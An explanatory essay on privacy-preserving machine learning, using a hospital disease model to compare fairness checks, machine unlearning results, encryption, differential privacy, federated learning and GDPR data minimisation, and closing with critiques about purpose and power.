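The hospital may decide that it doesn't need to record patients' ethnicity to predict the disease. But suppose the model misses the disease in 30% of ill patients from one ethnic group and in 10% of all others. If the group makes up 5% of ill patients, the model misses 11% of them overall, which looks fine. Without data on ethnicity, the hospital can't find out that the model works worse for that group.

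Removing a sensitive column doesn't make the model fair either. Postcode, language and medical history can together reveal ethnicity, just as waist size reveals weight, so the model can still treat ethnic groups differently. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) accepts that checking for discrimination sometimes requires sensitive attributes, but says this doesn't justify using them without limits. Before collecting them, an organisation should settle whether it may lawfully do so, what it will use them for, who will have access, how long it will keep them and how far it will anonymise them.

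A hospital could follow this by asking a sample of patients for their ethnicity, keeping the answers from the people who build the model, and deleting them after the test. The sample can't be very small, though. If it includes 400 ill patients, only about 20 will come from the minority group, and a true miss rate of 30% could plausibly be measured as anywhere from 10% to 50%. The hospital would have to ask proportionally more people from the minority, who may have the most reason to worry about a record of their ethnicity.

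Minimisation can be unfair to small groups. Ganesh and colleagues warn that it tends to remove data that resemble the majority's, since these are the most redundant, and so leaves minorities more exposed. Anonymisation often deletes rare values instead, which hides people in these groups but can make the model less accurate for them.

Some unfairness doesn't show up in the data. *Just AI Governance* gives the example of groups that never had access to a service and so hardly appear in its records. If some people can't get an appointment at a hospital, comparing error rates among its patients won't reveal how the system fails them.

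### Removing people after training

A patient may ask a hospital to erase her data after the hospital has trained a model on it. Deleting her record from the training data doesn't remove its influence on the model's parameters. Machine unlearning aims to produce the model the hospital would have had if it had never used her record.

Exact methods achieve this by retraining without her data. To save time, the hospital can divide its patients into ten groups, train a separate model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. It then has to retrain only the model for her group. But each model learns from fewer patients, which may reduce accuracy, and ten deletion requests from random patients would typically require retraining six or seven of the models.

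Even exact unlearning removes only what the model learned from the deleted record. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that the remaining data may contain related information. If a daughter's notes mention her mother's Huntington's disease, a model retrained without the mother's record can still learn about her disease.

Retraining a large language model for every deletion request would cost too much, so developers use approximate methods that adjust the existing parameters. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's error on the text it should forget. Some other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", and others change how its inner layers represent the text.

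Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 approximate methods in *PrivUn*. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, then tried to make it forget personal details such as email addresses. They asked the model for each detail directly, then again after briefly training it further on 50 examples. An attacker could do the same with a downloaded model or through the fine-tuning services some providers offer. The table gives results for three of the methods, each applied to a fifth of the personal data, and a score for how well the model still answered questions about the news.

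| Model | Details recovered by asking | Recovered after further training | News score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO, a more controlled variant | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| RMU, which changes inner layers | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

Gradient ascent and NPO seemed to work almost perfectly until the further training brought most of the details back. The fair comparison is the 13.1% for the retrained model, which was trained without the emails and presumably got some addresses right by following the usual pattern of names. RMU came close to that level but ruined the model's answers about the news. Some methods backfired. After one that replaced the right answers with random ones, the model output 40.7% of the details when prompted for them.

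Chen and colleagues found that most methods mainly change the last layers, which turn the model's internal calculations into words, and leave much of the information in earlier layers. The model therefore stops giving an answer that it could still produce. Methods that train the model to give a fixed refusal were especially fragile. A model trained with one of them leaked nothing when asked directly, but it leaked 30.6% of the details when the prompt included a few examples of the expected answers.

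A model that passes a forgetting test in one language can fail it in another. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) taught models invented facts about fictional authors, then used unlearning in one language to remove them. After unlearning in English, a Llama 3 model passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its usual script. The test statistically compares the model with one that never learned the facts, so failing it doesn't mean that the model recited them. The researchers studied one method in detail, which had done better than six others in English, and they don't claim that the results would hold for real personal data.

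Unlearning can also create new leaks. An attacker who has the model from before and after a deletion can compare the two versions to work out what the developer removed, a risk that *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that the comparison can also make membership inference easier against people whose data stayed in the model, so one patient's deletion request could increase the risk to others.

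Developers have trouble proving that approximate unlearning worked, because the usual check compares the model with one retrained without the data, and they chose approximate unlearning to avoid that retraining. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a statistical test that doesn't need a retrained model. Lizzo and Heck want developers to state which methods they tried for recovering the data, since no set of tests can rule out every other method.

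The hospital's disease model is small enough to retrain from scratch, so the hospital has little reason to use an approximate method. For a language model, leaving personal details out before training is much safer than trying to remove them later. Staab and colleagues regard any later correction as a failed attempt at minimisation, because the data may already have leaked. If the hospital has given the old model to other clinics, they still have a version trained on the patient's record.

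## The techniques compared, and where they part from data minimisation

Most of the techniques described so far limit who can see patients' data or what a model reveals about patients. Few reduce how much data the hospital collects, as the last column of this table shows.

| Technique | Protects data from | Leaves exposed | Guarantee rests on | Main cost | Less personal data collected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
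| Central differential privacy (DP) | people who see the model | every record, to whoever trains it | mathematics, and a trainer who adds the noise correctly | accuracy, above all on rare facts | no, often more |
| Local DP | everyone, including the collector | general facts about groups | mathematics, and the software on people's own devices | a large loss of accuracy | less detail, usually from more people |
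| Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) | the server | the decrypted result, the time and size of requests | a problem nobody knows how to solve efficiently | speed | no |
| Secure multi-party computation (MPC) | each server operator and the other participants | the result, or everything if operators collude | operators who don't collude | communication | no |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | the machine's owner | the result, or everything if someone breaks the chip | the chipmaker, and whoever checks the code | dependence on hardware | no |
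| Federated learning alone | thieves who look for a central archive | updates that may contain whole records | the server's good conduct | work for the participants | yes, by the server |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation and noise | the server, and people who see the model | raw data where people already keep them | cryptography, and enough honest participants | accuracy and coordination | yes, by the server |
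| Codes and broader categories | recipients who can't match the records | the originals, and unusual patients | a guess about what attackers can look up | detail | no |
| Synthetic data | recipients of the copy | the originals, and any memorised records | tests, or DP | accuracy for small groups | no |
| Fewer people | everyone, for those left out | full records of those who remain | the data not existing | accuracy | yes |
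| Fewer or coarser attributes | everyone, for the facts left out | the remaining facts and whatever they predict | the data not existing | accuracy, and checks for bias | yes |

The two "yes" answers at the bottom assume that the hospital can tell in advance which data it needs.

Staab and colleagues also distinguish techniques by whether they act before or after data leave the patient. Anonymisation, synthetic data and central DP act afterwards, so the patient must hand over her full record and trust the hospital to protect it later.

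A formal guarantee isn't always the best protection, because it covers only the risk it is defined for. DP limits what a model reveals about whether a patient was in the data, but Staab and colleagues point out that this limit doesn't apply to an attacker who reconstructs a patient's attributes. Leaving a question about religion off a hospital's form provides no ε, but the answers can't be stolen from the hospital because it never collected them.

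### Three designs for one hospital

Suppose the hospital uses 20 facts about each patient to predict the disease, and a cloud company trains and runs the model on readable data. The hospital is considering three alternatives.

With encrypted queries, the hospital encrypts each new patient's measurements, and the cloud company uses FHE to run the model on them. This doesn't change how the model is trained.

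The hospital and four others use federated training to build the model, with secure aggregation and enough noise to protect each patient. The cloud company then runs the finished model on queries it can read.

When the hospital tries fewer attributes, it finds that age and five blood values predict the disease almost as well as all 20 facts, so it stops collecting the other 14 for this purpose. The cloud company still trains and runs the model on readable data.

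| Adversary | Encrypted queries | Federated training with secure aggregation and DP | Fewer attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Collect (training data on arrival) | sees 20 facts | sees 20 facts | sees 6 facts |
| T-Preprocess (training data before training) | sees 20 facts | stopped, unless inside a hospital | sees 6 facts |
| A-Store (the hospital's stored copy) | sees 20 facts | sees 20 facts | sees 6 facts |
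| A-Model (the finished model) | can attack it freely | limited by ε | can attack it, but for 6 facts only |
| I-Collect (a new patient's data on arrival) | sees 20 facts | sees 20 facts | sees 6 facts |
| I-Preprocess (a new patient's data on the way to the cloud) | stopped | sees 20 facts | sees 6 facts |

Of the six adversaries, encrypted queries stop one, and federated training stops or limits two. Collecting fewer attributes leaves all six with less to find, though it stops none of them. Each hospital in the federated design receives the model anyway, so it could also stop I-Preprocess by running the model on its own computers.

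Encryption and federated learning protect against more adversaries if they run on patients' own devices. If a patient's phone encrypts her measurements and keeps the key, the hospital can't read them either, which stops I-Collect. If the training data stay on patients' phones, T-Collect and A-Store have no central records to read. But doctors need to read a patient's results to treat her, so a hospital can rarely do either.

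The hospital could also combine all three designs. The cloud company would then see no readable records, and a stranger with the model would learn little about any one patient. The hospital would still hold six readable facts about each patient, which its staff and anyone who broke in could see.

### Which combinations work together

Removing attributes makes several other techniques work better. Encrypted calculations have less to process, which made a large difference to regressions under FHE in the Austrian tests. It also helps DP, because training with DP adds noise to every parameter, including those for useless columns.

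Removing people makes DP work worse. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the share of its patients who had a side effect. One patient changes the count by at most one, so the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε to the count. With n patients, the average error in the share is

1 ÷ (n × ε)

To keep this error at one percentage point, the hospital needs 100 patients at ε = 1 and 1,000 at ε = 0.1, so a stronger privacy guarantee for each patient requires more patients. Staab and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between adversaries, because central DP protects patients from A-Model but gives T-Collect, T-Preprocess and A-Store more records to steal.

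Sealed hardware combines easily with other techniques. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Confidential computing* describes a trend towards using it alongside MPC, homomorphic encryption and federated learning to make them safer or more efficient. For example, if each MPC operator keeps its shares inside a TEE, the operators would have to break into their own machines before they could pool the shares.

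Homomorphic encryption and DP seem to complement each other, since encryption hides the inputs and DP limits what the output reveals. But they interfere with each other, and *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes workarounds for two of the resulting problems. In the paper's method, several clients train a model that stays encrypted throughout. Each client holds a share of the secret key, so nobody can decrypt anything unless all of them cooperate.

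The first problem is how to use the finished model. The paper on POSEIDON, an earlier system, suggested keeping the model encrypted and adding noise to every answer, but every answer uses up some of the privacy budget, which limits the number of queries. Yıldırım and colleagues instead add noise once to the encrypted model and then decrypt it. Because post-processing can't weaken a DP guarantee, people can query the noisy model as often as they like.

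The second problem is that nobody can watch the training, so the clients can't tell when the model is good enough to stop training or whether one client's poor data are making it worse. In the new method, the server occasionally copies the encrypted model and adds noise to the copy, and the clients decrypt only the noisy copy. Training continues from the original, so the noise doesn't build up. But each inspection reveals a little more about the clients' data.

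The team tested this on handwritten characters from 100 writers, five of whom contributed in each of 500 rounds. In the comparison method, the clients used no encryption and added noise to every update.

| Noise level | Method | Test loss (lower is better) | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | DP only | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| Low | Encrypted training, noise at release | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| Low | Encrypted training, inspected every round | 0.86 | 8.43 |
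| High | DP only | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| High | Encrypted training, noise at release | 1.09 | 4.32 |

The combination gave a better model and stronger estimated privacy at both noise levels. Some of the gain comes from having the server add the noise instead of the clients. Without encryption, four clients in a round can collude, subtract their own updates and noise from the total, and see the fifth client's update hidden only by that client's noise. When the server adds the noise to an encrypted sum, the clients have no noise of their own to subtract, so each client's update is hidden by noise with five times the variance. This works only if the server doesn't tell any client what noise it added.

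The ε values are estimates based on how well certain attacks worked, so a stronger attack might reveal more. The team only simulated the encryption. Its privacy estimates required 4,000 training runs, and training a small image model just once under real encryption has taken up to a week. The combination looks worthwhile in principle, but a hospital would find it hard to run.

### Does hiding data count as minimising them?

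Techniques that hide data work equally well for good and bad purposes. An insurer could use FHE to predict which applicants are likely to become depressed. The cloud company running the model would learn nothing about the applicants, but the insurer would still turn them down. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025) makes a similar point about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The scandal resulted from unethical collection and sharing, not a security breach, so better encryption would not have prevented it.

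Encryption can also make misuse harder to detect. A regulator who inspects a server that computes under FHE may be able to see which model is running, but not the data or the results. The regulator can't check whether the model works worse for one ethnic group unless the key holder cooperates.

Goldsteen and colleagues therefore treat minimisation as a "slightly different goal" from those of differential privacy and encryption. They take it to mean collecting only the data an organisation can show it needs.

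Staab and colleagues define data minimisation in machine learning more broadly, as any change to the data that reduces the information available to any of the six adversaries. Their definition includes encrypting the data. Some official guidance is similarly broad. PANELFIT's *Implementing data minimization principle*, which draws on advice from Spain's data protection authority, lists federated learning, DP and training on encrypted data as ways to minimise, alongside deleting categories that hardly affect the result. A study for the European Parliament, which Goldsteen and colleagues cite, proposes that minimisation may sometimes mean making data harder to connect to a person instead of reducing the amount of data.

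Federated learning has the strongest claim to data minimisation of the three techniques on PANELFIT's list. Austin, Lie and colleagues (2022) wrote in a submission to the US government that it "achieves data minimization" because the server doesn't gather the data, but that it doesn't provide privacy on its own.

The wording of Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR favours the narrower view. It requires personal data to be limited to what the purpose needs, while the definition by Staab and colleagues includes neither purpose nor necessity. Collecting answers to an unnecessary question and encrypting them would therefore meet their definition but still breach the article. Their definition is useful for sorting techniques, but it isn't a legal test. They acknowledge that DP only partly meets the legal requirements, because it acts so late.

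Article 25 gives the broader view more support, because its duty to process only necessary data by default also covers how accessible the data are. Suppose the hospital needs six facts per patient and sends them to the cloud company in readable form. Engineers who have no need to see those facts can then read them. If encrypted or federated training would work as well at a reasonable cost, the hospital would find it hard to argue that the readable copy was necessary. Article 25(1) lets organisations consider the state of the art and the cost of implementation, so the hospital wouldn't have to accept a language model that runs thousands of times slower.

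Under the GDPR, hiding data can be part of minimisation, but it can't replace deciding which data to collect. A hospital should first work out which facts it needs, then choose a technique that shows them to as few people as possible.

DP is harder to fit into this order because it can increase the number of patient records the hospital needs. The hospital could argue that the extra records are necessary to build a model that is both accurate and safe to release. That seems reasonable if it plans to publish the model, but much less so if only its own doctors will use it.

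### When the use itself is wrong

Data minimisation is also a weak test of whether a purpose is acceptable. The insurer could cut its form to the three questions that best predict depression and claim to have minimised its data. To stop it, a regulator would have to rely on other rules, such as the duty to be fair and the general ban on processing health data.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity instead judges privacy by how information is used. It holds that people share information with certain expectations, and that a use violates their privacy if it breaks those expectations. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that the expectations depend on five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is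 passed on. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable use into a violation.

When a woman tells her doctor about a miscarriage, for instance, she expects the doctor to use the information for her care. If the hospital tells her employer, the recipient changes. If the hospital uses her record to train a model that helps a company sell baby products, the conditions change, even if encryption hides the record from everyone who works on the model. Using the record to train a model that helps doctors detect a disease is much closer to what patients expect.

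Brown and colleagues use this theory to argue that the usual safeguards for language models protect data but may not protect privacy. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob mentions it to Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote doesn't remove the secret, because Bob's messages also contain it. Redaction software may catch the word "divorce" but miss Bob's question about who will have custody of the children.

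DP has a similar problem, because it protects each user's contribution, and Alice's secret is spread over several users' messages. If ten of her friends discuss the divorce and the model has an ε of 1 per user, the guarantee for the secret could be as weak as ε = 10. A developer could treat the whole group as one unit, but groups have no natural maximum size. For example, more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of confidential financial records, for a year before publishing anything.

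In some situations, any sharing is a violation. Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, admitted to sharing data from its conversations to help a company train language models for customer service. Someone who writes to a counsellor in a crisis doesn't expect this, whether or not the helpline removes names first.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its writers explicitly meant for public use. Developers would have trouble deciding what qualifies, because few people who post online say what uses they accept, and some posts reveal other people's secrets. Developers would also lose much of the text that models now learn from.

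One part of the argument is out of date. In 2022 the researchers could cite chatbots that failed to recognise sensitive situations, and current models are much better at this. But recognising a sensitive situation protects a secret only from people who ask the model about it, not from someone who has downloaded the model and can extract its training data.

### Who controls the system

Other critics are concerned with power, because a company that can't read people's data may still be able to use the data to influence what people see and do. Veale (2023), in *Some Commonly-Held but Shaky Assumptions about Data, Privacy and Power*, argues that large technology firms have less and less need to hold data, because they can analyse it in encrypted form or on people's own devices. They can even target individuals this way. For example, a phone could infer from its owner's messages that she is short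 of money and show her adverts for loans, without sending any of those messages to the phone's maker.

According to Veale, a firm's power then comes from its ability to run the protocol and make users follow it. Few organisations have that ability. A start-up could write a similar program, but only the company behind an operating system can install it on a billion phones. Laws based only on how much data a company holds may therefore fail to address its influence.

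Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic showed this kind of power. In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a system that let phones record nearby phones without a central database, and leading privacy experts praised it. Britain had been building an app with a central database, but iPhones restricted how the app could use Bluetooth, and the government switched to the companies' system in June. The companies' design kept a government from building a record of who had met whom, but it also gave two companies a large say in how a national health service could trace infections.

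In *The ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Shrishak (2026) examines two prominent projects that their organisers eventually abandoned, and warns that reducing privacy to confidentiality can entrench existing concentrations of power. In *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning*, van Daalen, Jacquemin and colleagues (2025) object that treating privacy as a mathematical problem suits the organisations that control the data. They would judge a system by the harm it does to the people the data describe, a standard the insurer's model fails to meet however small its ε is.

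Hiding personal data can also weaken people's legal rights over that data. *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash*, by Veale, Binns and Ausloos, describes a four-week trial in 2016 by Transport for London (TfL). TfL recorded more than 500 million connection requests from passengers' phones at 54 stations and disguised the phones' identifiers. Knowing where someone was at four different times is enough to single out most people in data of this kind, so a capable attacker might still find a passenger. But if she asked TfL to copy or delete her records, TfL would have trouble telling which were hers. It would need more certainty than an attacker, who can tolerate some wrong guesses, because it could break the law by sending her someone else's movements.

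Veale and colleagues suggest building separate systems to handle such requests and telling people which rights a design makes harder to use. They don't conclude that organisations should stop disguising data. The effect on rights matters more if a company that receives encrypted or coded data no longer counts as processing personal data, because patients then lose these rights against it.

Stadler and Troncoso (2022) raise a different objection in *Why the search for a privacy-preserving data sharing mechanism is failing*. They dispute the promise that technology can make detailed records safe to share for any purpose. Researchers want such records so they can search for unexpected patterns, but attackers can use the same detail to identify people. Stadler and Troncoso conclude that organisations may have to give up some uses of data, and the business models that depend on them. *Purpose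 First*, a later policy paper that Stadler co-wrote, criticises European data-sharing plans for relying too heavily on privacy technology. It recommends starting from the purpose of sharing and then asking what level of privacy is possible.

Stadler and Troncoso also offer a good reply to the complaint that these techniques ignore purpose. If people agree on a narrow task beforehand, encryption and DP can enforce that agreement. For instance, researchers who use an encrypted system for genetic data can get answers only to a fixed set of questions, whereas a readable copy of the data would let them ask any question.

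How well this works depends on who can refuse a new task. Under FHE, the cloud company can run any program on the encrypted records, but only the hospital can decrypt the result. In an MPC system with two servers, either operator can refuse to take part. With a TEE, the hospital can release its key only to a program it has approved. A report on confidential computing by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), an American think tank, notes that a TEE can also restrict who may supply data and which outputs are allowed, and that attestation lets others verify these rules. This partly answers the worry about auditors, because they could check the rules without reading any patient's record.

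These controls can also help smaller organisations. Two hospitals that train a joint model with MPC don't have to hand their records to a large technology company, and each can withdraw if it dislikes the next project. A phone user has much less control. She can refuse a new calculation on her messages only if the operating system's maker lets her, and most people will never know about the calculation.
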